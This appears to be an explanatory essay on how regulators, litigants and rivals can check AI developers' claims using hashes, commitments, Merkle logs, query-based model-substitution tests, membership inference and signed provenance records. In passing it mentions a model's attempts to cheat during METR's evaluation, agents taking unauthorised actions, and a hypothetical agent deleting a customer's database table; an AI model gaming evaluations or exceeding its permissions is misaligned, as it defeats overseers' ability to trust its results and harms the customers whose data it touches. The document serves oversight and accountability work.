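# How outsiders can check claims about an AI system without trusting its developer

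## What it means to check a developer without trusting it

Companies that build AI systems make factual claims about them. A company may state that an outside tester examined the model now on sale, or that no copyrighted novels went into the training data. Verification means finding out whether such a claim is true. Regulators, opponents in court and competitors often have no reason to trust the company, but methods drawn largely from cryptography and hardware security let them check some of these claims themselves. The developer, known in technical papers as the prover, is the party that makes or runs the AI system. The verifier is the outside party that checks the claim.

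In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR access to the "final checkpoint", the model's finished weights (the numbers that training produces). The access was through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns the model's replies. METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, although its measurements varied widely depending on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat. Customers also send text and get replies. Neither they nor METR hold the weights, so nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that METR tested the same weights that customers use. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists whether the audited version of a model is the deployed one as a question still without an answer.

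Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, split any finding about an AI system into two assertions. The first is that somebody evaluated a particular configuration and found some property. The second is that people who later use the system under the same name get that same configuration. Careful testing supports the first assertion but has no bearing on the second.

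Sometimes a developer releases a different model under the same name as the one outsiders tested. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 and reported scores of 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), also from ARC Prize, reports that the o3 released the following April scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium one. The foundation knew that it was a different model because OpenAI said so. The scores alone would not have shown this, since OpenAI also gave the public version less computing power per question.

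Routine maintenance can also break the link. Ristea and Mavroudis tested the most detailed label OpenAI offered, a string called system_fingerprint that was returned with each reply and, according to OpenAI, identified the configuration behind it. Between March and May 2026, they collected 69,600 of these strings by sending one fixed prompt, with fixed settings, to six model names. The most stable name, a dated version of GPT-4o of the kind researchers treat as frozen, returned 37 different strings, and the most common one covered only 18.8% of its replies. Plain gpt-4.1 returned 223. OpenAI does not publish what makes the string change, so a new one may mean only that a different server is running the same weights. Outsiders cannot tell whether the model itself has changed, so the label is useless as evidence. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated.

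### Artefacts, reports and opinions

An audit artefact is a record, measurement or proof that a verifier can test without relying on the developer's word. The test could be recomputing a number and comparing the results, and a wrong artefact has to fail it.

Most of what developers and auditors now publish still requires some trust in the developer. A system card is the developer's own description of a model and its test results. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that argues step by step, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. A reader can find flaws in the argument but usually has to take the evidence as given.

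A laboratory can publish a safety case, invite outside auditors and release a system card with the results. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, argued in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (August 2026) that outsiders still cannot confirm that the system the auditors inspected is the one the public uses, or that the transcript of the inspection is complete. The developer may change the model it calls "Model 4.5" without changing the name. Tang wants each deployed version to carry a fingerprint of its contents as part of its name, protected hardware to record the tests, and a third party to hold an identical copy for later release. The fingerprint would do little without the other measures, because a customer who uses the model through an API has no file to compare it with.

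An independent auditor's opinion is worth more than a developer's description of itself, but outsiders must then trust the auditor. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reported that the review changed none of its conclusions, but noted that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information, and advised readers not to treat the exercise as "robust formal oversight". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits, and the auditor can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level. The paper places the best current practice at the lowest level and considers the top two not yet feasible.

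Even a perfect audit of an AI model would not show that the replies the public sees come from that model. Garg, Goel and colleagues point out in *How can Cryptography help with AI regulation compliance?* that financial audits do not have this gap, because everyone reads the same balance sheet that the accountant certified.

Artefacts support narrower claims. Confirming that two files are identical doesn't show whether either one is a safe model. Judging safety still takes a report and somebody's opinion, but the artefact identifies which system the opinion is about.

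### Three verifiers

How much an artefact must prove, and how much it may reveal, depends on who is asking.

| Verifier | Access | Power to compel | Motive to dispute the result | What the developer fears it will learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The public product, plus documents the law requires | Strong, within its own territory | Moderate: it must defend its finding but need not want a particular answer | Trade secrets that might leak; breaches it was not looking for |
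| Litigant | The public product, plus what a court orders the developer to hand over | Indirect, through a judge, and confined to the dispute | Strong: money turns on the answer | Internal files that support further claims |
| Rival company or state | The public product, if the developer sells to it at all | None, short of an agreement | Strong: it loses if the developer's claim stands | Weights, training methods, the size of the developer's lead |

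The public product gives a verifier very little information. *CertClaim* (2026), a proposal for auditing coding agents, assumes that an auditor sees only what the API returns. The developer controls everything behind the API, including the weights, the hidden instructions it adds to each request and the numerical format of the calculations.

Legal orders, or assessors placed inside the company, can obtain a developer's documents, but someone still has to show that the documents match the system. After reports in December 2025 that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, the European Commission opened proceedings and a coalition of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version of the model produced the images and which version xAI later deployed as the remedy.

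A rival country cannot order a foreign developer to submit to checks. Reuel and colleagues single out international cases as ones where the party checking a claim and the party proving it may have little trust in each other. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), written from Tsinghua University in Beijing, begins with a report by Britain's AI Security Institute of 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models. For that count, a reader in Beijing has to trust a British government body that tested American products.

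Handing over the weights would answer many of these doubts, but developers have obvious reasons to refuse. The weights took a huge investment to produce, and some of their abilities are dangerous in the wrong hands. Verifiers also have secrets to protect. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators who will not show a developer their test questions, because questions that leak into training data inflate later scores. The paper's pilot put Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a private set of questions inside protected hardware, which was meant to hide the questions from Google and the weights from the testers. The paper describes no check that those weights are the ones Google serves to its customers, so even this unusually careful arrangement does not solve the METR problem.

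Evidence that would convince a rival has to work without legal powers and without exposing the model's weights. Such evidence would also convince a regulator, but a regulator might accept evidence that a rival would not.

### The tools

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file changes at all. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any input into 32 bytes. The word "hello" gives a value that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 value, so two people whose files have the same hash can be confident that the files are identical. A corrected typing error and a retrained model both produce a new value, so the hash doesn't show how large a change was.

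A digital signature ties a message to whoever holds a secret key. The signer computes the signature with that key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If a developer signs the line "agent deleted customer table, 14:02", it cannot later change the time without invalidating the signature, and it will struggle to deny having signed. But the signature is no evidence that the deletion took place at 14:02, because the developer could just as easily have signed a false line.

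A commitment is a published value, often a hash, that ties a developer to a piece of information it can reveal later or never. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025), a commitment reveals nothing about the content (hiding), and the developer cannot later match it to different content (binding). Say a developer hashes its list of training files together with a long random number and publishes the hash in March. If an author sues in October, the developer can produce the list and the number, and the author's expert can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. The random number matters most when the content is easy to guess. Without it, anyone could uncover a secret "yes" or "no" by hashing both words and seeing which one matched.

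If a developer publishes a single hash over a million records, checking one record means disclosing all of them. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, avoids this. For a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) records, the developer hashes every record, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 hashes. It repeats the pairing until, after 20 rounds, one hash remains, called the root. Publishing the root commits the developer to the whole log.

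Suppose a litigant asks about one record. The developer supplies the record, its position and the hash of its neighbour. The litigant's expert hashes the record, joins the result to the neighbour's hash and hashes again to get the value for those two records. The developer then supplies the hash of the neighbouring pair, and the expert repeats the step to get the value for four records, then eight, and so on up to the root. If the final value equals the published root, the record was in the log when the developer published the root. This proof takes 20 supplied hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, whereas sending the hashes of all the records would take about 33.6 million bytes. For n records, with n a power of two, the proof needs 32 × log₂ n bytes, so doubling the log adds only 32 bytes. The other records stay private, provided that nobody can guess their contents.

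A check is sound if a false claim has only a negligible chance of passing, and complete if an honest developer passes. For example, a taster claims to be able to tell two wines apart, and a sceptic tests the claim by pouring one of them at random, out of sight, 20 times. A taster who is bluffing has to guess, and has a one in 1,048,576 chance of being right all 20 times. With 40 pours, the chance falls below one in a trillion. A taster who can tell the wines apart gets every pour right, so the test is complete as well as sound.

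Checks on AI services often lack one property or the other. *CertClaim* reports that some existing tests of which model a service is running wrongly flag honest developers who have made a permitted change to how they run the model, and that others miss a substitute derived from the claimed model. Loosening a test's tolerance does not fix both faults, because a test that allows harmless variation also allows a close imitation.

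### Four methods and four kinds of claim

Four methods use these tools to produce audit artefacts. With signed logs, a developer signs records of what its system did and adds them to a list in which others can detect later changes. Reproducible builds let anyone compile the same source code into a bit-for-bit identical program, so people can link the program's hash to source code they can read. In remote attestation, a processor signs a statement of which software is running on it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that the developer performed a computation correctly and reveals nothing else about the secret inputs.

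The methods differ most in which claims they can support. A reply claim is that a particular output came from a particular model. A customer of GPT-5.6 Sol would need one to know that METR's findings apply. A training claim concerns the data, procedure or computing power used to produce a model. An author suing over a novel cares about the data, while a rival state may care more about the computing power. An action claim is about what an AI system did, such as the commands an agent ran before a customer's database disappeared.

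An absence claim is a claim that something did not happen or that nothing was left out. Tang's demand for a complete transcript calls for one, and a developer's assurance that it never trained on the novel is another. The Merkle proof above cannot verify such claims because it shows only that a record is in the log, and the developer chose what went into the log. Checking a random sample of the entries cannot reveal an entry that nobody wrote, either.

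## Turning a statement into a claim that can be checked

The statement "We did not train on your books" is too vague to check. "Your books" might mean the e-book files a publisher sells, pirated copies, or passages quoted by reviewers. "Train" might cover only the first long run over general text, or also later rounds in which a model learns to follow instructions. A verifier can check the claim once it specifies an object, a time, a test and a result that would prove it false.

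| Statement | Object | Time | Test | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We did not train on your books" | The novels named in the complaint, and any file that shares a 40-word passage with them | Every training stage of the model with a stated hash | Search the training files that the developer committed to before the complaint | A matching file, or a training file missing from the list |
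| "This is the model we tested" | The weights file whose hash the evaluator recorded | Every reply sold under the product's name in June | Check replies that the verifier picks at random against that file | A reply that the file could not have produced |
| "The agent only read the data" | The commands one agent ran for one customer | 14:00 to 15:00 on a stated day | Compare the signed log with the customer's own database records | A deletion in that hour |

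The search in the first row is practical if the training data are available. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) searched 8.3 tebibytes of training text for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, looking for any run of 40 or more words that also appeared in their test documents. They removed 156 overlapping documents. The search may have missed shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps, so the claim has to state the 40-word minimum.

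A model's published cutoff date is supposed to mark the end of its training data, but it doesn't prove that the developer never used a later article. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, point out that a developer may update a model without changing the date, and that OpenAI acknowledges its training data may include later material.

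A claim that a service runs a particular model needs to define "the model", because tests differ in what they count as a departure from it. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) counts any observable departure from the declared model against the provider, including compressed weights and hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, accepts a list of ordinary settings as honest and looks only for a different model. The same service could fail the first test and pass the second, and both results could be correct.

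### Commit first, choose afterwards

If a developer publishes the hash of its training list only after an author complains, it can first delete the author's novels, and the hash will match the shortened list. A hash published before the complaint rules this out, because the developer did not yet know which titles to delete. The earlier hash shows that the list has not changed since then, but not that it was ever complete. The developer could have left every pirated book off the list from the start.

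The verifier must choose what to inspect after the developer has made the commitment, and the developer must be unable to predict the choice. If a regulator announces that it will inspect records 5, 90 and 4,012 of a log, the developer needs to get only those three records right. If the regulator instead draws the numbers at random after the developer has published the log's Merkle root, any false record might be inspected.

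Verifiers should also decide on their tests in advance. An auditor who runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of flagging an honest developer, has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm, and could report only that one. *API-TAIL* guarded against this by setting its thresholds and comparisons before scoring any reply from a commercial service.

### Testing for a substituted model with queries alone

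A verifier with no legal powers can still buy access to a model and send it prompts. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used such access to test whether a commercial service's model matches a trusted copy. The auditor sends the same prompts to both and checks whether replies differ more between the two sources than within each. The measure counts the positions at which two replies have the same token (a word or part of a word). In trials on models with compressed weights and models that watermark their text, the median chance of detecting the change was 77.4%, using 25 prompts, an average of 10 replies per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In summer 2024 they audited 31 commercial endpoints, or service addresses, for Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar, and 11 of the endpoints gave replies that differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

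A difference in replies doesn't necessarily mean the provider has substituted another model. Providers choose how random the replies are (the temperature), discourage repetition or add their own instructions, often without documenting this. *API-TAIL* tries to distinguish these practices from secretly answering some requests with a cheaper model.

The auditor collects one reply to each of 200 prompts and runs the claimed model's public weights to see how surprising each reply is to that model. For a reply of L tokens the score is

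z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²), summed over t = 1 to L,

where sₜ is the surprise at token t (minus the logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the surprise the model would produce on average at that point, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprise. The auditor then picks the single temperature that brings the sum of the 200 scores closest to zero. Honest settings tend to shift the whole batch, so this step absorbs most of their effect. Replies from another model still stand out individually, and the auditor counts those with z above 3. The threshold for that count comes from simulated honest audits under 16 to 19 different settings. For each setting the auditor finds the count that 95% of honest audits stay within, and uses the largest.

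On 26 honest commercial endpoints the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. Detection depended heavily on the substitute. These are the chances of catching a provider that claimed to serve Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, with 200 requests:

| Reply settings | Substitute | 5% of replies swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's defaults, up to 400 tokens | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
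| Provider's defaults, up to 400 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Provider's defaults, up to 400 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Fixed settings, up to 30 tokens | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 9% | 33% | 73% |

The third row is worrying because a developer that wanted to swap models secretly would already have its own previous release, and with default settings the test almost never detected that swap. Older tests did worse under the same conditions. After the researchers recalibrated adapted versions of the rank-based test and of Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate the same honest settings, neither detected any 10% substitution with 200 requests.

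The method also needs the claimed model's weights, so nobody outside OpenAI could use it on GPT-5.6 Sol. Gao and colleagues' test needs only sample replies, so a customer could use it to compare a closed service's current replies with earlier ones. That might reveal a change since June, but it would not show which version METR examined.

For closed models, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared unofficial resellers with the official API. It audited 24 endpoints at three resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. Eleven (45.83%) failed a fingerprint check, which compares replies to chosen prompts with the known response patterns of many models, and three more deviated substantially. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. The paper treats a drop like that as a difference of unknown cause.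 It suggests substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and it treats that match as supporting evidence rather than proof. A reseller could also change the model the day after an endpoint passes. Because the audit uses the official API as its reference, it can't test whether the developer itself serves the model it claims to.

Some services return the probability of each token along with the text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that tests on those probabilities give stronger guarantees than tests on text. However, the developer decides whether to provide the probabilities.

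### Membership inference and the false accusation

Queries can also help check claims about a model's training. Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. Training on a text usually makes the model assign it a higher probability, and most tests look for that rise. Researchers long judged these tests by average accuracy. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that a test should instead be judged by how many training texts it finds while wrongly flagging very few other texts, for example 0.1% of them. Most earlier tests did poorly by that measure.

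Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that for a commercial model, nobody can establish how often the test would wrongly indicate that the developer had used the text. A court would need to know this rate. Measuring it means retraining the model repeatedly without the text, but outsiders don't know the rest of the training data, and retraining a large model is prohibitively expensive.

Researchers therefore run the test on texts the model cannot have seen, such as articles published after the cutoff date, and count the false alarms. But later articles mention later events, and the test may be detecting that difference. Articles from the weeks just before and after the cutoff are more alike, but they are a small part of any author's work. The developer may also have last copied the website a year before the cutoff, so the model may not have seen even the earlier articles.

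Comparing a model's probabilities for a published text and unpublished alternatives can't establish that the model was trained on the text, because it may have learned the same details from other sources. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been as likely as "Harry Potter". If a developer removes every page of the novels from its training data but keeps Wikipedia, reviews and fan pages, the model will still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne". The test would then wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the novels.

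Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe how an accused company could discredit an auditor in court by running the test on records very similar to the disputed ones and showing that it flags those too. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that a positive score cannot prove an individual copyright claim, since it may come from similar texts. It is easier to get evidence that a model was trained on "this novel or material close to it" than on one particular file, but the broader claim may not be what the novel's author has to prove.

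Zhang, Das and colleagues propose a test for whether a model was trained on a text, which must be set up before the text is published. A newspaper adds a random nine-digit number, called a canary, to an article. Later it measures the probability the model assigns to each of the billion possible numbers, and ranks them. If the developer never used the article, the model is independent of the newspaper's draw. At most k numbers can occupy the top k places, so the chance that the real one is among them is at most k/|X|, where |X| is the number of possibilities. The real canary would then have at most a one-in-a-million chance of ranking in the top 1,000. The test needs no retraining, but the number must be drawn at random and be unlikely to be quoted elsewhere. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) develops less conspicuous canaries, but has tested them only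 in simulation. Watermarks work similarly, by hiding a random pattern in the choice of words. For an author whose books came out years ago without a mark, the remaining option Zhang, Das and colleagues give is to get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word.

Other papers have tried to fix the tests for unmarked texts. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) generates artificial comparison texts, then subtracts the differences a classifier can detect from the wording alone. This reduces the problem of mismatched texts but leaves the Harry Potter problem, because a model can still learn about the real text from fan pages, and the artificial text has none. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) and *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) aim to limit the share of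 texts identified as training data that were not in fact used for training.

The most direct reply is to retrain the model. Banaei and colleagues could do this with OLMo 2 because the Allen Institute had published its training data, the order of that data and the training recipe. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents matched for subject and difficulty, randomly chose one document from each pair, and added the chosen documents to a rerun of the model's 50-billion-token mid-training stage. The institute's original run, which did not include those documents, served as the comparison.

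In 85.4% of the 4,832 main pairs, the model's probability rose more for the document it had trained on once than for that document's partner. But with a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unused documents, the test detected only 3.8% of the used ones. If 5% of the documents being tested were in the training data, 83% of those flagged would be false positives. The standard procedure for limiting the share of false positives among flagged documents flagged none when applied to the basic score, even when half of the candidates had been used in training.

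Groups of documents gave much better results. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the developer had used a collection, at a 5% false-positive rate. That figure assumes a near-perfect reference model, which no litigant has. With an earlier published version of OLMo 2 as the reference, the test needed 87 pairs. The test can also fail when the documents are poorly matched. When the researchers compared 13 unused arXiv papers with posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, it gave a false positive in more than 99.9% of trials.

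Outsiders can measure the false-positive rate for a small model whose developer has published everything, but that is the developer that least needs checking. The objection that the rate can't be measured still holds for closed models. Membership inference on a large, well-matched collection might justify demanding a company's training records, but it is weak evidence that the company used one particular book.

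### How many records to check

Once a developer has committed to a set of records, a verifier can pick some at random and check them thoroughly. Let f be the fraction of records that are false. One random pick misses the false records with probability 1 − f. If the picks are independent, n of them all miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

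If 1% of the records in a log are false, a verifier who checks 299 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If 0.1% are false, the verifier needs to check 2,995. The number needed for a 95% chance is approximately 3/f, where f is the fraction of records that are false. The size of the log hardly matters. If 1% are false, 299 samples give about the same chance with a hundred thousand records as with a billion. These figures assume that the check detects every false record in the sample.

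Sampling works well against large-scale cheating. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) considers a state that hides a forbidden training run by splitting it into a thousand small jobs, and concludes that inspectors needn't examine every job. If they check each one with a probability of 1% and can recognise a forbidden job, they have a 99.996% chance of catching at least one of the thousand.

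Random checks are unlikely to find a single altered record in a large log. In the log of 1,048,576 records from the Merkle tree example, 299 random checks have a 0.03% chance of including the one record showing who deleted the customer's database. For a 95% chance of finding it, the verifier would have to check 95% of the log. The customer should therefore ask for the records from the afternoon of the deletion rather than rely on a random sample.

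### The covert adversary

A 95% chance of detection falls far short of soundness, which allows a false claim only a negligible chance of passing. Whether it is good enough depends on who might cheat. Cryptographers traditionally assumed either a party that follows the rules while trying to learn secrets, or one that will do anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) added a covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. They thought this described many companies and governments, which could not risk the embarrassment.

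Their definition includes a deterrence factor ε, between 0 and 1. If a strategy would succeed in cheating with probability p, the honest parties must detect it with probability at least ε × p. Lower values take less computation to achieve. In their protocol for two parties computing on private data, building three copies of the scrambled computation (with a matching setting for the inputs) gives ε = 1/2, and building ten gives about 9/10.

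The less likely a developer is to be caught cheating, the larger the penalty has to be. If the developer keeps its gain whether or not it is caught, cheating is unprofitable when the chance of being caught, ε, times the penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose that falsifying 1% of the records in a million-record log would save the developer $10 million. With 299 checks, a penalty of about $10.5 million is enough. If falsifying just one record would save the same amount, the penalty would have to be about $35 billion.

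A verifier is more likely to catch a developer that cheats repeatedly. If a developer cheats 20 times, with an independent one-in-two chance of detection each time, its chance of never being caught is about one in a million. This reasoning doesn't hold for a party that needs to cheat only once, or that values the prize above any penalty the verifier can impose. A state that expects a decisive military advantage from a secret model might be such a party.

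### Why absence is harder to show

Sampling can find false entries in a set of records, but a claim that something does not exist is about what lies outside the set. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can show it has a powerful AI system by demonstrating it, but cannot show in this way that it lacks one. Likewise, a company can open one research team's records to inspectors, but can hardly show that no other team exists.

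Membership inference doesn't fill this gap. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that a negative result in tests on image generators does not prove that the developer left an example out of the training data. For OLMo 2, more than 96% of the documents that the model had trained on tested negative at the 1% threshold.

Harack and colleagues identify three ways inspectors deal with the difficulty of proving that something is absent. They ask for declarations, which replace a vague claim of absence with definite statements about listed sites and activities. They look separately for anything missing from the declarations, since one undeclared item refutes a claim of completeness. And they account for an input that exists in a known, finite amount. If a developer's chips could perform 100 units of computing in a year and the developer can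 account for 97, it can have hidden at most 3. That arithmetic fails if the developer has secret chips. Finding those is a task for the methods that look for undeclared computing. This kind of accounting is also hard to apply to training data, because anyone can copy a file and it is extremely difficult to prove that nobody did.

### Telling a fault from a cheat

Deterrence also depends on what happens after a check fails. A hash mismatch doesn't show the cause, which could be a swapped model or a single bit flipped by a memory error. Measurements that vary in degree are more informative.

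Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, measured how much honest results vary. They compared logits, the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token, for Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Running the same model on the same input in batches of different sizes changed the logits by at most 10.91 in total, because computers round numbers differently depending on the order of the sums. The smallest deliberate change they tried, one step of further training on one piece of text, changed them by at least 471. They recommend a threshold of 15 to 20. Rounding therefore can't explain a large mismatch, though the result covers only small models with public weights and the alterations the researchers tried.

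Text alone offers no such gap, and the verifier has to know what honest providers do. The Qwen developer's own endpoint passed *API-TAIL* only because the researchers had counted settings that discourage repetition as honest. They knew from an earlier study that the developer used such a setting, and would otherwise have flagged the genuine model.

Some honest records will fail at any threshold. If hardware faults spoil one record in 1,000, a sample of 299 will include at least one bad record 26% of the time. A verifier that treats every mismatch as fraud would accuse an honest developer in about a quarter of inspections, but excusing every mismatch would remove any deterrent. The two sides can measure the normal fault rate beforehand and agree on how many failures will trigger a closer look. Rerunning the disputed step often helps, because a random memory error is unlikely to recur, while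 a substituted model will keep giving the wrong result. But a configuration mistake will also recur, so a repeatable mismatch shows that the claim is false but doesn't prove intent to deceive.

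## Signed logs and provenance records

To check an action claim such as "the agent only read the data", a verifier needs a record made when the agent acted. The software that runs an AI agent usually keeps a transcript of the agent's commands and their results. But the transcript is normally an ordinary file on the developer's computers, so the developer can change any line.

Signing each line of a log does little to stop the developer from falsifying it. The developer can still drop the line "agent deleted customer table, 14:02", or sign a milder one in its place, and every signature in the log the customer receives will be valid.

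A hash chain makes log entries harder to remove because each new entry contains the hash of the one before it. Suppose the agent opened the database at 14:01, deleted the table at 14:02 and sent a report at 14:03. If the developer removes the deletion, the hash stored in the 14:03 entry no longer matches the entry before it. The developer can repair the chain by recomputing and re-signing every later entry, which takes a computer moments. So the chain protects the customer only if someone outside the developer already holds one of the later hashes. If the developer sent the customer the hash of the 14:03 entry that afternoon, no rewritten chain can match it.

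Long chains are cumbersome to check. To prove that the first of 1,048,576 entries belongs to a chain with a given final hash, the developer must supply a hash for every later entry, or about 33.6 million bytes. With a Merkle tree, the same proof takes 640 bytes, so large public logs use trees. The log's operator adds a batch of entries, recomputes the root, and signs it together with the number of entries.

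### Consistency proofs and witnesses

The 640-byte proof, called an inclusion proof, shows that one record is in the log. A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains every record in an older version, unchanged and in the same order.

If a log doubles from 1,048,576 entries to 2,097,152, the old tree becomes the left half of the new one, so the old root is one of the two hashes just below the new root. The operator supplies the other, a 32-byte hash that covers the new entries and is the whole proof. A verifier who kept the old root joins the two hashes, hashes the result and compares it with the new root. If the operator had changed a single old record, the left half would have a different hash and the comparison would fail. When a log grows by other amounts, the proof can need more hashes, but never more than ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 for a log of n entries. For about two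 million entries, that is 22 hashes, or 704 bytes.

An operator can still keep two logs. It might show the customer a version without the deletion and show a regulator the true one. If each version is append-only, both parties will receive valid proofs. They will discover the deception only if they compare roots.

Independent parties called witnesses do this comparison for everyone. Each witness remembers the last root it saw. When the operator publishes a new root, the witness checks the consistency proof and adds its own signature only if the new log extends the old one. Users then reject any root without enough witness signatures. If a log has ten witnesses and users require seven signatures, two conflicting roots would need 14 signatures in total, so at least four witnesses would have to sign both. In general, with n witnesses and k required signatures, the operator needs at least 2k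 − n witnesses who are dishonest or whose keys it has stolen. Witnesses don't read the entries, so their signatures aren't evidence that the entries are true.

### Certificate Transparency

The web has used public logs of this kind for more than a decade. When a browser connects to google.com, it receives a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to that domain. Browsers trust many authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for any domain. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates for google.com and other sites. Somebody used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Google had no list of issued certificates where it could have found the false one.

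*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes how that breach led to Certificate Transparency, a system of logs that anyone can inspect. An authority submits each new certificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate, typically within 24 hours, and the authority delivers these promises with the certificate. Chrome has rejected new certificates without them since 2018. Domain owners, or firms they hire, watch the logs for certificates they never ordered. In September 2015 Google found one for google.com, issued without permission by Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec. Google then required Symantec to log all its new certificates.

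As Meiklejohn and colleagues stress, the system lets a domain's owner detect a false certificate and hold the authority responsible, but it doesn't prevent the authority from issuing one, so a logged certificate can still be false. Detection works because browsers refuse unlogged certificates, which means a dishonest authority gains nothing by skipping the log, and because domain owners know which certificates they ordered.

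Certificate Transparency does not require witnesses. Chrome instead requires promises to record the certificate from logs run by at least two different operators, which makes it harder for one operator to hide a certificate. Sigsum, a newer log for software signatures, uses witnesses.

### What AI developers sign

Signing is common for some of the things AI companies produce and barely exists for others.

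| Object | Format | Signed claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model files | OpenSSF Model Signing, usually through Sigstore | This publisher released exactly these files | In use, but usually optional |
| Software builds | in-toto statements, graded by SLSA | This service built this program from this source code | In use for ordinary software |
| Training records | in-toto statements about data, code and settings | This model came from these inputs | Proposed |
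| Images, video and sound | C2PA | This tool or camera produced this file | In use in some cameras, editing programs and image generators |
| Agent actions | Signed log entries | This agent ran this command | At the draft stage |

People who download an open model need a way to check that it is the file its publisher released. Sigstore, a public signing service for open-source software, lets publishers sign files without guarding a secret key for years, and Meiklejohn and colleagues adapted it to models. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as Google or Microsoft, and its computer creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account and typically expires after ten minutes. The publisher signs the model's hash with the secret key, which is not needed again. It then sends the hash, signature and certificate to Sigstore's public log,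 Rekor, which returns proof that the log includes them. Users download this evidence with the model, hash their own copy and check that the result matches the signed hash.

Hashing takes up nearly all of the time needed to sign a model or check its signature. On a machine with 128 virtual processors, hashing and signing Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, which is about 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes, and all but 0.6 seconds of that was hashing. Google's gemma-2b, at 14 gigabytes, took 1.4 seconds. Checking the signature adds about 6 milliseconds to the time users spend hashing.

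A user who checks the log entry can be confident that they have the same version of the model as everyone else. The signature is not evidence of how the publisher trained the model or how it behaves.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of the signing tool in April 2025, and NVIDIA uses it for models in its own catalogue. Earlier voluntary schemes attracted few users. Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing open models, lets publishers sign uploads with keys they manage themselves, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found such signatures on fewer than 2% of the site's models. PyPI, the main public registry of Python software, dropped a similar option in 2023 because few people used it and a significant share of the signatures could not be verified. Maven Central, a registry for Java software,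 requires developers to sign what they publish, much as certificate authorities have to log the certificates they issue.

#### Build and training records

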